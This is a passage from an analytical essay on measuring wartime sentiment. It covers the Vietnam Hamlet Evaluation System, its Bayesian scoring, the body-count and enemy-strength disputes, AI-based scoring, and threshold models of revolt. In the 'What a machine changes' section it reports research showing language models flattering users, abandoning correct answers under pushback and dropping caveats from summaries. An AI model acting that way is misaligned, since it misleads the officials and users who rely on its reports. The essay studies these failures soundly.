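Here that is 2.1 divided by 33.2, or about 6 per cent.

The design of the comparison partly explains the low correlations. Villagers could answer questions on only 16 of the system's 35 topics, and the students interviewed about five people per hamlet. The students could not safely visit hamlets rated E or V, and all but one of the 106 hamlets in the sample were rated B, C or D. Correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary little, so including the worst hamlets would probably have raised them. Hamlet chiefs may also have agreed with advisers because the chiefs supplied much of the advisers' information.

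The interviews with forty advisers show how they graded hamlets. Only 18 had some command of Vietnamese. Three-quarters used the district chief as a source, although a good report on the district reflected well on the chief. In a typical month, 16 of 39 advisers visited at least 80 per cent of their hamlets, while 13 visited fewer than 60 per cent. Those 13 included seven of the eleven advisers who thought their district was insecure, so advisers tended to have less first-hand evidence about insecure districts.

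The advisers spent an average of about 12 hours a month compiling the information and filling in the forms, though one needed only 45 minutes and another took 40 hours. In 12 hours, an adviser with 40 hamlets to rate had about a minute per indicator for each hamlet.

Many advisers also misread the definitions. Some gave a hamlet an E for health care because no military medical team had visited, even though a good government clinic was a short ride away. The full instructions covered this case, but the small-print worksheet did not mention it. Others could not tell whether "refugee" included people who had fled North Vietnam in 1954. Of the 40, 28 had difficulty matching what they saw in a hamlet to the indicators.

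Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. They thought it reasonably reliable for security trends but less so for development, where advisers were more optimistic than the other raters. Their conclusion is fair for the security figures but generous for the rest. Adding up thousands of hamlets cancels out random mistakes, but not a bias that advisers share, such as their optimism about development. Pool and colleagues replied that a constant bias leaves the trend intact, as Home Intelligence had argued about its weekly reports. They found no sign that advisers raised their grades over the course of a tour. But only 1 of 11 newly arrived advisers was markedly more optimistic than the analysts, compared with 4 of 13 who had been there for more than seven months. These numbers are too small to show whether the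 bias was constant.

The study appeared in May 1968, three months after the Tet offensive, but the researchers had begun collecting data the previous August. It therefore could not show how well the ratings had reflected the Viet Cong's preparations.

The researchers warned that the system was not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. They also noticed that an adviser's grade could change either because the hamlet had changed or because the adviser had come to understand it better. They proposed marking the second kind of change with an asterisk so that nobody in Saigon would mistake it for a change in the hamlet.

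### The Bayesian processor

The Pentagon responded to doubts about the advisers' judgement by taking most of the judging away from them. From July 1969, instead of giving letter grades, advisers answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions of fact, such as whether a guerrilla squad operated in the village or whether the local government collected taxes. A computer turned the answers into a grade, using the same rules for every hamlet in the country. *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reconstructs the procedure from papers and magnetic tapes.

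The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 topics, called submodels, such as enemy military presence, education and land tenure. For each topic, the computer started with equal probabilities that the hamlet was an A, B, C, D or E. It then used Bayes's rule to revise those probabilities after every answer. This required figures for how often that answer would occur among hamlets of each grade.

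The example below uses two questions and invented probabilities. An adviser reports that nobody saw armed guerrillas in the hamlet and that nobody attacked it.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each grade at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| How often such a hamlet has no guerrillas seen | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of each grade after this answer | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
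| How often such a hamlet has no attack | 90% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of each grade after both answers | 62.8% | 27.9% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

To get from the first row to the third, the computer multiplies each starting probability by the figure below it, which gives 18, 12, 6, 2 and 2 per cent. It then divides each by their total, 40 per cent, so that they add up to 100. It does the same again with the second answer. Finally it gives an A 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, and works out the average:

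5 × 0.628 + 4 × 0.279 + 3 × 0.070 + 2 × 0.016 + 1 × 0.008 = 4.50

The unrounded average is 4.504, which the computer rounds to the nearest whole number, 5, giving the hamlet an A on this topic. If the designers had set the chance of no attack in a B hamlet at 62 per cent instead of 60, the average would be 4.499 and the hamlet would score 4, a B.

The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down. A hamlet that scored 4.7 on one topic and 4.5 on another therefore got a 5 and a 5, which combined to an A. If the second score was 4.49 instead, the hamlet got a 5 and a 4, which combined to a B.

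The probabilities came from a postal survey of field officers, who were told by letter that they had "been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Each officer estimated the probabilities for one topic. The estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. In the worked example, a two-point difference in one of these averages was enough to change a grade.

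A second weakness is that multiplying the probabilities assumes the two answers are independent among hamlets of the same grade. But guerrillas seldom attack a hamlet they never enter. After the first answer alone, the example hamlet would average 4.05, a clear B. If the second answer mostly repeats the first, the computer has counted the same fact twice and raised the hamlet from a B to an A.

The revision still solved some problems. Advisers in the Mekong Delta and the highlands no longer needed to agree about what deserved a C. The probabilities were classified, so advisers could not work out which answer would change a hamlet's grade. But they could still see that "no attack" was a better answer than "attack", and the computer's rules could not correct a false report. The new questions also did not give advisers more time, better Vietnamese or safer roads.

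In January 1971 the system's managers changed how the computer combined the topics, giving more weight to politics and less to economics. A hamlet's grade could therefore change that month even if nothing in the hamlet had. Because the managers had kept the answers, analysts could regrade earlier months under the new rules, which they could not have done with an adviser's impressions. After the American advisers left, South Vietnamese officials filled in the reports until January 1974.

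### Critics, defenders and scholars

In a memoir, the former adviser David Donovan wrote that overworked advisers handed the forms to subordinates, filled them in hastily and inflated their answers to show progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste and delegation were probably common but doubt that his experience was typical. Scores tended to fall over the period they studied, which they would not expect if advisers everywhere had been feigning progress. Gregory Daddis, a historian of the war's statistics, thinks that the data collectors worked hard enough and that the main failure lay with those who relied on summary figures without thinking about what they meant.

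Robert Komer, who directed CORDS, defended the system in 1970 on similar grounds. He called Vietnam "the most extensively commented on but least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and suggested that academics might have to be the ones to make full use of the data. He was largely right, because scholars have found uses for the data that officials at the time did not.

The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher published one such study in 2009. Kalyvas had argued that selective killing, in which an armed group targets individual informers, happens mostly in places the group dominates but does not fully control. Hardly anyone dares to defy a group that has full control, and people are too afraid of both sides to inform when control is evenly split. Testing this theory requires a measure of control for thousands of places, which the hamlet data supply. Kalyvas and Kocher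 found that the Viet Cong's selective violence broadly fitted the theory.

Some of the questions behind the security grades concern violence, which complicates such a test. If a killing lowers a hamlet's grade, violence will appear to be concentrated in badly graded hamlets whatever the theory predicts. Researchers can avoid this by building their own measure of control from the answers, leaving out the questions about attacks. They can do this only because the individual answers survived along with the final grades.

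In 2011 Kocher and Kalyvas, with Thomas Pepinsky, found that hamlets bombed in September 1969 had more Viet Cong activity in the following months. But the Americans bombed places where the Viet Cong were already active. The researchers tried to correct for this by using Viet Cong activity in July and August to isolate part of the variation in bombing. Dell and Querubin object that earlier activity probably affects later activity directly, so this method cannot separate the effect of the bombs from that of the guerrillas who were already there.

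### Bombing by rounded score

Dell and Querubin found a better way to separate the two, using the system's own rounding. Declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security among the factors planners considered when allotting each week's air strikes. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of them in advance against a quota. Because the system rounded its scores, two hamlets with almost identical answers could receive different grades. Planners saw only the rounded grades, so they would treat the lower-graded hamlet as less secure.

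The researchers first had to recover the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed or saved. They found the advisers' answers on tapes that had survived because someone subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They used these to reproduce every rounded score on the tapes. They then measured how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest cutoff between two grades, and compared about 12,000 hamlets with scores just above or below a cutoff.

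Hamlets just below a scoring cutoff had air or artillery strikes near their homes in a larger share of months in the next quarter than hamlets just above it. The gap was 5.4 percentage points, against an average share of 28 per cent. Until the American withdrawal, it averaged 4.4 points.

Several checks support the view that the grade itself caused the difference:

- Before the computer assigned the grades, hamlets on either side of a line had similar levels of bombing, Viet Cong activity and public services.
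- During the trial run in 1969, the computer calculated grades but nobody passed them on to planners. Hamlets just below a line were not bombed more that year.
- Hamlets did not bunch just above the lines, as they would have if advisers had been able to nudge them over.
- The grade did not noticeably change where ground troops, naval forces, local militia or development teams went.

The table shows the estimated effect of increasing bombing from none to the average level until the American withdrawal. The margins of error are calculated from the standard errors Dell and Querubin report.

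| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Effect of average bombing | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points | ±22 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points | ±20 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points | ±11 |
| Viet Cong attack | 16% | +9 points | ±9 |

Bombing also weakened the government it was meant to help. It made the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes, and reduced access to primary schools by 16 points and participation in non-communist civic groups by 13. Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily, but few people moved.

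The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A hamlet just below a line had only 4.4 points more bombing than one just above it, which implies a difference of four or five points in the chance of a guerrilla squad. To estimate the effect of average bombing, the researchers in effect multiplied the measured difference by six, which assumes that each additional month with a strike does as much harm as the one before. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of their grade. Planners would have bombed a hamlet with a known enemy headquarters whatever its grade, and such strikes may have had different results.

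Most of the data on bombing and its effects came from advisers' answers. An adviser might have reported more guerrillas in a bombed hamlet to justify the bombing, or fewer to show that it had worked. Dell and Querubin therefore also checked the armed forces' records and the attitude surveys that Vietnamese interviewers carried out in the same years, and found similar patterns. This agreement is also some of the best evidence that the advisers' answers described something real.

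Westmoreland expected firepower to destroy the enemy's morale, but in these villages bombing seems to have strengthened the enemy. The result may not hold everywhere, since Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell substantially after Russian shelling of villages in Chechnya.

Dell and Querubin also compare hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The Marine Corps commanded the northern region and put small units in villages alongside local militia, while the Army in the region to the south relied more on heavy firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks and better public services in the areas the Marines had targeted, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The Marines and the Army differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

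Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. Planners who looked only at the grades could easily have taken the decline as confirmation that they had been right to judge the hamlet insecure. Without similar unbombed hamlets for comparison, they could not see that the bombing was part of the cause. The grades had been influencing which individual hamlets were bombed, the use that Pool and colleagues had advised against.

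### A language model in the adviser's place

A ministry today could give the adviser's job to a language model. Every month the model would read whatever officials, aid workers, journalists and residents had written about each town, then grade the town on a list of indicators.

This would fix several of the faults that Pool and colleagues found. The model could read the local language, would not tire after the fortieth town, and would be given the full instructions every time. If the ministry found the model misreading "accessible clinic", it could correct the wording and regrade every earlier month in an afternoon. But the model would still depend on other people's observations. Advisers who visited most of their hamlets agreed with the analysts somewhat more often than other advisers did, and a model cannot visit any. In a dangerous district, its main source might be the same district chief.

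Following the example of the 1970 revision, the ministry could ask the model for facts, each with the passage that supports it, and leave the grading to a published formula. A person could then check any answer against its source. The model should also be allowed to answer "unknown". Otherwise, if it is given a report of a town's school closing, it may guess that the militia has gone too, and a formula like the one in Saigon would count that guess as additional evidence.

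Developers may offer agreement between models, or between differently worded prompts, as proof of quality. The 1968 study shows why they should report it alongside chance agreement. If two models each call 90 per cent of towns secure, they will agree on about 82 per cent of towns even if each picks those towns at random. Agreement on 85 per cent would then be only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Pool and colleagues also compared advisers with people who had separate sources of information, whereas two models reading the same reports are not independent in this way. A better test would be to send local interviewers to a random sample of towns, including the worst ones if they can go there safely.

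Replacing a model can also distort the figures. A new version may grade every town a little differently, which would make the national figure jump in the month of the change. The researchers' asterisk would be useful here. The ministry could also grade the same few months with both versions and publish both series, so readers could see how much of the jump came from the software.

Cut-offs cause the same trouble for a modern score as they did for the old one. Suppose a town's score averages 4.4 over many runs of a model, and single runs typically differ from that by 0.2. If an A requires 4.5, the town would get one in about three runs out of ten. Planners who saw the decimals and the range would know that this town and one at 4.6 are nearly indistinguishable. They would still need a cut-off to decide which towns get troops, aid or bombs, but a person could review the towns close to the line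 before anyone acts.

A cut-off can also help an evaluator. If an agency sends aid to every town below a certain score, it can compare towns just above and just below the cut-off a year later to learn whether the aid helped. Dell and Querubin used this method to study the effects of bombing, but they did so nearly half a century afterwards, too late to help the villagers. The agency could do it while the programme is running if it records each town's exact score and what happened there afterwards.

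Such a comparison depends on records that the owner of a commercial system may not keep or release. Dell and Querubin could recalculate every grade because they had the answers, the probabilities and the rules for combining them. A vendor might treat the equivalent records as a trade secret, or retire the model so that nobody could rerun it. The Hamlet Evaluation System was not open either. Its probabilities were classified, villagers could not challenge a grade, and some of the tapes survived only because of a lawsuit. A government that buys an AI score can require in the contract that the vendor keep the source texts, prompts, model version and unrounded scores, and give them to an auditor.

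## How the figure is reported and used by leaders

Complete records let an auditor recalculate a score, but leaders rarely look at them. They get a figure that has passed through several offices, and people in each office may have a reason to change it.

### Officers judged by their counts

In Vietnam, a platoon counted the bodies after a fight, and the number went up through company, battalion, brigade and division to Saigon. At each level, an officer reported to the person who would write his evaluation. Askonas points out that officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months. Building support for the government took far longer, so an ambitious commander looked for a result he could produce within his tour, and killing the enemy was the surest. Staff officers also had short tours, and Crane (2012), reviewing Gregory Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, notes that they had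 no incentive to design a better system.

Douglas Kinnard, who headed operations analysis at Westmoreland's headquarters in 1966 and 1967, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't" (*Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91*, 2013).

Kinnard later returned to Vietnam as a general, retired and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a questionnaire of 60 items to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 110 of them, or 64 per cent, replied. Jones (2026) summarises the results, which Kinnard published in *The War Managers* (1977):

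| Subject | What the generals answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Body count | Often inflated | 61% |
| Kill ratio (enemy dead per American dead) | A misleading way to estimate progress | 55% |
| Aims of the war | Not as clear as they might have been, or rather fuzzy | 68% |
| Search-and-destroy tactics | Unsound, or sound only at first | 58% |
| South Vietnamese army | Adequate, with a better than even chance of holding out | 57% |

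Even if every general who did not reply thought the counts were honest, 39 per cent of the whole group thought they were often inflated. The survey answer does not show how large the inflation was. The finding was also slightly overstated in the retelling. According to the obituary, Kinnard told *The Washington Post* that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones gives.

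History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes a written comment from one general, who said that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Askonas cites the 9th Division, which reported 10,899 enemy dead in one operation but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Guerrillas often carried off the weapons of the dead, but the ratio also suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, went on to a higher command.

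Units inflated their reports, but the national total may not have been badly wrong, because many of the enemy's dead went uncounted. Ashbrook Center's *Body Counting* points out that Hanoi later admitted to 1.1 million soldiers killed, more than the Americans had claimed. But the pressure to produce bodies also changed what units did. One general in Kinnard's survey shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions meant to raise the count.

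### Goals set in hamlet grades

The hamlet grades at first had some protection from this pressure. When Pool and colleagues studied the system in 1967, every provincial official they asked denied using a rise or fall in the grades to judge an adviser's performance. Only one adviser in forty said that he graded with his superior's reaction in mind. Two said that they had refused when the South Vietnamese district chief pressed them for particular grades. The researchers found no sign of deliberate inflation, although advisers graded 31 of 106 hamlets higher than the analysts did and only two lower. They warned that as the system became more prominent, officials would be tempted to judge advisers by the grades, and they advised against doing so.

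In November 1968 the Americans and the South Vietnamese government began the Accelerated Pacification Campaign, mainly to raise about a thousand contested hamlets to at least a C within three months. Advisers helping to run the campaign also supplied the grades used to judge whether it had worked.

Such a goal was easier to reach than it sounds because the scoring counted services as much as security. A D hamlet with 40 points could reach the 45 needed for a C if officials improved five services by one grade each, even if guerrillas still came at night. Officials also had a reason to focus on hamlets just below the cutoff and leave the worst ones alone.

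The grades rose, and the historian Richard Hunt writes that American officials in Saigon judged the campaign a watershed. US Army units had supported it more than any earlier pacification effort. The CIA was more critical and thought the South Vietnamese government lacked the skills and resources to do better. But a CIA paper on the Viet Cong's reaction gives the campaign's defenders some good evidence. It found a wide gap between the Viet Cong's calls to strike back and their actions, which the CIA took as a sign of weakness. So security probably improved, but the grades alone could not show how much of the rise came from better security and how much from the choice of hamlets and services.

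Vietnam War Commemoration's *MACV Strategic Objectives Plan Reemphasizes Pacification* similarly concludes that the command met many of the statistical goals in the plan General Creighton Abrams adopted after succeeding Westmoreland, but that the statistics did not necessarily reflect real improvement.

### Bargaining over the enemy's strength

The number of enemy fighters mattered as much as the number killed, because Westmoreland's strategy depended on killing them faster than Hanoi could replace them. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* uses the agency's files to reconstruct the argument over how many fighters there were. Ford, a retired CIA officer, thinks the agency's analysts were mostly right, but he also criticises its leaders.

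| Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | 600,000 | Sam Adams, a CIA analyst |
| May 1967 | 292,000 | Westmoreland's command |
| May 1967 | About 500,000, perhaps more | CIA, to the State Department |
| September 1967 | 249,000, plus 85,000 political workers; part-time forces left uncounted | Compromise between the CIA and the command |
| November 1967 | At most 208,000 | Intelligence estimate for the President |

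Most of the difference came from part-time forces, including villagers who defended their own hamlets. The command argued that these forces had little military importance and that nobody had good information about them. CIA analysts replied that they made up a large part of the enemy's effective strength. Both positions were defensible, and an honest report could have given the total with and without these forces.

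The cables show that officials also worried about how the press would react to a higher figure. Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, warned in August 1967 that counting the self-defence forces would raise the enemy total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the command had given the press a figure of about 299,000. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told a CIA colleague that he personally agreed with a figure of 500,000 but had to keep the total under 300,000. Robert Komer, the head of CORDS, reportedly told the CIA's negotiator, George Carver, that the true figure was "beside the point".

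Carver had complained to Washington that the command was stonewalling, but he gave way after three days of argument. Participants disagree about whether Richard Helms, the agency's director, ordered him to. Helms recalled in 1992 that he had wanted the argument settled and that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to".

The compromise had defenders inside the CIA. R. Jack Smith, who headed its analysis, thought it would have been dishonest to insist on a high figure that rested on "spongy" evidence. Carver later argued that the enemy's inability to follow up the Tet offensive of early 1968 showed the agreed figures were about right. That is some evidence about the size of the full-time forces, but little about the number of villagers who mostly stayed in their hamlets. The uncertainty Smith described was a reason to publish a wide range, but the command announced that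 enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. The November estimate did say that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger than its military force, but only deep in the text, far from the table of figures.

### The good news of 1967

The White House had been trying since the summer to build public support for the war. Ford reports, from the recollections of the CIA officer George Allen, that the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, asked the agency in September for a list of positive developments only. The agency wrote one, and Helms attached a note saying it was not a true picture of the war. Rostow removed the note before giving the list to President Johnson. Every item on the list could have been accurate and Johnson would still have been misled, much as Churchill was when Cherwell left out the main finding of the Hull survey.

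On 21 November, a week after the estimate appeared, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing. But a 1968 CIA paper concluded that rural security had been getting worse in many areas since at least August 1967.

CIA headquarters played down bad news as well. On 8 December its Saigon station reported that captured documents called for all-out, coordinated attacks across South Vietnam. Carver told Rostow not to take this as the agency's considered view. The Tet offensive came as a shock when it began at the end of January. Ford mostly blames the optimism of senior officials, but the low count of fighters contributed by making that optimism easier to defend.

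Choosing which measure to report can have the same effect as falsifying one. The command in Vietnam produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day, and History News Network observes that a commentator could find statistics there to support almost any view of the war. Bithorn (2014) writes in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* that, four decades later, coalition headquarters in Afghanistan stressed the number of attacks the enemy started because that measure showed the most favourable trend. He proposes a new version of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which would give commanders information about the population but would not stop them from choosing which parts to publish.

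### When leaders stop the reports

Nazi leaders went further and restricted the reports themselves. The security service's *Meldungen aus dem Reich* became gloomier after the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, complained in his diary that April that they contained too much detail and went to officials who could not tell what mattered. The national leadership, he wrote, did not need to know whenever someone in a small town let off steam. An informer's anecdote is indeed weak evidence about a nation, but Goebbels could have asked for better evidence.

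In June 1943 the service replaced the *Meldungen* with reports on particular subjects and sent them to fewer people. In the summer of 1944 Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi Party's central office, and Robert Ley, who ran the state labour organisation, forbade their officials to help with the reporting, and it largely stopped. The service was independent of Goebbels's ministry, so it could report that propaganda was failing, but its survival depended on other Nazi leaders.

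### What a machine changes

A classifier has no career incentive to please a general, and if a ministry runs the same software on every province, governors don't grade their own provinces. But people still write the reports that the software reads, and others decide how to use it. The vendor wants to renew its contract, the buyer may need to justify a programme, and the operator chooses the prompts, search terms and cut-offs.

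Those choices let an operator raise a figure without falsifying anything. Suppose the true level of support for a war is 40 per cent, and ten reasonable settings give readings scattered at random around it, with a standard deviation of five points. An operator who reports the highest of the ten every month will announce about 48 per cent on average. The ministry can prevent this by fixing the settings before seeing the results, or by publishing all ten readings.

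Language models can also shift their answers towards what a user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford University asked three leading models questions in mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, usually to correct ones, but in 15 per cent of all cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If an analyst tells a model that the minister expects morale to be rising, the model may defer in the same way, and there is no answer key for morale to check its answer against.

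Buyers may even prefer such a model. Myra Cheng and colleagues, also at Stanford, reported in 2025 that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became surer that they were right, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. An intelligence agency may be more sceptical than people discussing their own conflicts, although Rostow was not.

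Automated summaries can omit the doubts an analyst included. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Three of the models turned limited findings into broader claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the researchers had asked for accuracy. The odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times higher for the models' summaries than for those by human writers. Dropping a caveat has the same effect as Rostow's removal of the note, but here nobody decided to remove it and nobody may notice. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so a buyer would have to measure the rate for the model it uses.

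Whoever receives the score has to decide whether to believe it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

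On those figures, an assistant helps on average if it is right more than three-eighths of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Deferring to a good system is therefore often sensible, but everyone who consults it risks being wrong about the same things at the same time. In 1967 Adams and Hawkins could each see that the official count was too low, partly because they had worked through the evidence themselves. If analysts see only the score, fewer will be able to object.

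### A chain of AI agents

A recent proposal would put machines at most of these points. In *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI*, Giordano and Annett (2026) suggest using AI agents to study how adversaries think, from single leaders to whole societies. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains senior American officers, but they write in their own names. They describe a plan, not a working system.

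In their example, separate agents analyse political discourse, leaders' psychology, cultural narratives and social-media sentiment. Another agent brings in research on stress and the perception of threat, and others compare the results with historical precedents. A supervising layer combines everything into one assessment and updates it as new information arrives. The system would also build "cognitive digital twins", models of a person, an organisation or a population that estimate how it would respond to events.

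Suppose a planner asks whether a population is about to turn against its government, and five agents, each starting from even odds, report a 60 per cent chance. If their evidence is independent, the supervising layer should multiply the five odds of 1.5 to 1 together, which gives 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. If all five drew on the same exiles' posts, the right answer is still 60 per cent. The Hamlet Evaluation System also counted related answers separately, but its advisers' questionnaire was at least the same every month. Agents that choose their own sources would have to record them, or the supervising layer could not estimate how much their evidence overlapped.

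The system's errors would be hard to find because Giordano and Annett want to use it to act "left of bang", before an adversary does anything hostile. If the system warns of an attack, the government intervenes and no attack comes, the intervention may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat. An agency that counts every such case as a success will gain confidence in the system whether or not it works.

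Giordano and Annett sensibly ask for an uncertainty estimate with every assessment, competing models that challenge the prevailing view, human review of important decisions, and independent validation. They do not say which recorded outcomes the validators should use. They also propose a single centre for intelligence analysis and operational planning. This could help planners understand the analysis, but it would also put the people who measure an adversary's will beside colleagues whose plans depend on their findings.

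### Which safeguards have worked

The best-documented safeguard is a second set of estimates from people who do not answer to those being judged. In 1966 Robert McNamara, who had come to doubt the military's claims of progress, asked the CIA whether the Vietnamese communists had the will to go on. The agency replied that planned American measures were unlikely to deter them. General Bruce Palmer, a historian of the war, thought this study did much to change McNamara's mind. In April 1967 McNamara asked the CIA for regular figures on enemy strength, which it could send him without the military's agreement. The arrangement broke down when Helms, the CIA director, told the civilian and military analysts to settle on one number. A government that pays for independent estimates should probably show its leaders where the estimates disagree.

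Hiding the hamlet formula seems to have helped too, since Dell and Querubin found no sign that advisers were manipulating scores to move hamlets over the cut-offs. But outsiders cannot check a secret formula. One compromise is to show the weights to an auditor but not to the people who supply the data.

Published uncertainty has a weaker record, because leaders and their staff could leave it out when they quoted the number. Speeches repeated the totals from the 1967 estimate without its caveat. A range in the headline is harder to remove. Experiments suggest that admitting doubt reduces public trust less than officials often fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five studies with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly.

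Dissenters need both protection and a way to change the result. A CIA account of Adams's case lists his chances to argue his view, including a conference in Honolulu and the drafting of the November estimate. He lost each time, and in 1975 he took his complaint to *Harper's* magazine, in an article listed in the historian Edwin Moïse's guide to the dispute. Hawkins testified about the ceiling only when Westmoreland sued CBS in the 1980s over a documentary about the count.

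The promise of anonymity in Kinnard's survey drew out criticisms that few generals had made in public, but Kinnard had to work to keep it. After *The War Managers* came out, Westmoreland telephoned him several times to ask which general had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to tell him. When CBS subpoenaed the questionnaires for the libel case, he hired lawyers to resist. The anonymous answers could still be wrong. Most of the generals expected South Vietnam's army to hold out, and it collapsed the year after they answered.

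Analysts can protect their independent opinion by writing it down before they see an AI score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first in an experiment with 199 participants. People followed wrong advice less often with these methods than when they simply saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most, so an agency that chooses software by how much analysts like it may well discard the safeguard.

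## From attitude to action: can sentiment predict revolt, surrender or resistance?

Even if a ministry measures opinion accurately and reports it honestly, its leaders have to guess what people will do, because someone deciding whether to protest, desert or take up arms thinks about how many others will do the same.

### One person's threshold

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

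If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, too small a change for any survey to detect. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

A more eager crowd can be less likely to riot. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that if all 100 people have a threshold of 1, meaning each will join only after someone else has, everyone is eager to riot but nobody will start.

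The general rule is that the share of people who have joined by the next moment equals the share whose threshold is no higher than the number already taking part:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r* is the share taking part and *F*(*r*) is the share of people with a threshold of *r* or less. The process stops when the two are equal. Granovetter applied the rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About 6 people in 100 riot when the standard deviation is a little under 12.2, and nearly everyone riots when it is a little over.

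Chance also affects the size of a riot. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to go first. In another 14 per cent, one person will start and nobody will follow. Just over half the crowds produce at most one rioter, but the same city can also produce a riot of 100, so an analyst would learn little about the city from watching one protest fizzle out.

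Macy and Evtushenko objected that real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. They gave everyone a small chance of acting against their threshold, so that a person still waiting for another 20 per cent of the crowd to join had about a 2 per cent chance of joining anyway at each step. When thresholds had an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, only a quarter of the simulated crowds ended in a nearly complete riot if people followed them exactly, but all did with the added randomness. Crowds of 1,000 reached that point faster than crowds of 100, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

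This result helps people who build indicators, because in a large population where many people are close to acting, the exact spread of thresholds may matter less than Granovetter thought. But the same randomness started riots in simulated crowds that had too few instigators, and Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Neither paper tests its model on a real uprising, and both models assume that everyone can see how many others have joined.

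### Fear and not knowing

A person's threshold for joining a protest depends on what they want and what they risk. Suppose a country's thresholds average 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 13. By Granovetter's rule, nearly everyone ends up protesting. If the police shoot some demonstrators and everyone's threshold rises by two percentage points, the protest instead stops at about 4 per cent of the population, though nobody's opinion of the government has improved. A sentiment index would stay level or, if the shootings made people angrier, show rising discontent just as revolt became less likely. Similarly, in Germany in 1944, the Gestapo usually kept low morale from turning into resistance.

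People also have to know that others are acting. If an internet blackout hides half the protesters from everyone else, the same country's protest again stops at about 4 per cent, even without shootings. Preference falsification has a similar effect before a protest starts, because people who hide their opinions make one another feel alone. That is presumably why the fake Iranian accounts described earlier posted videos of people shouting from balconies.

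Experts can also fail to foresee a revolution when people hide their opinions. Macy and Evtushenko note that scholars have used preference falsification to explain why so few people foresaw the Iranian revolution. In August 1978, five months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation.

Asking people directly about their thresholds would be unreliable, because few know how many neighbours would have to march before they did, and those who do know have reason not to tell a stranger. If everyone answered accurately, 1,000 interviews would give the average threshold to within 0.8 of a point, enough to tell the country before the shootings from the country after them. But inaccurate answers that shifted the average by two points would reverse the forecast.

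### Afghanistan in 2021, Ukraine in 2022

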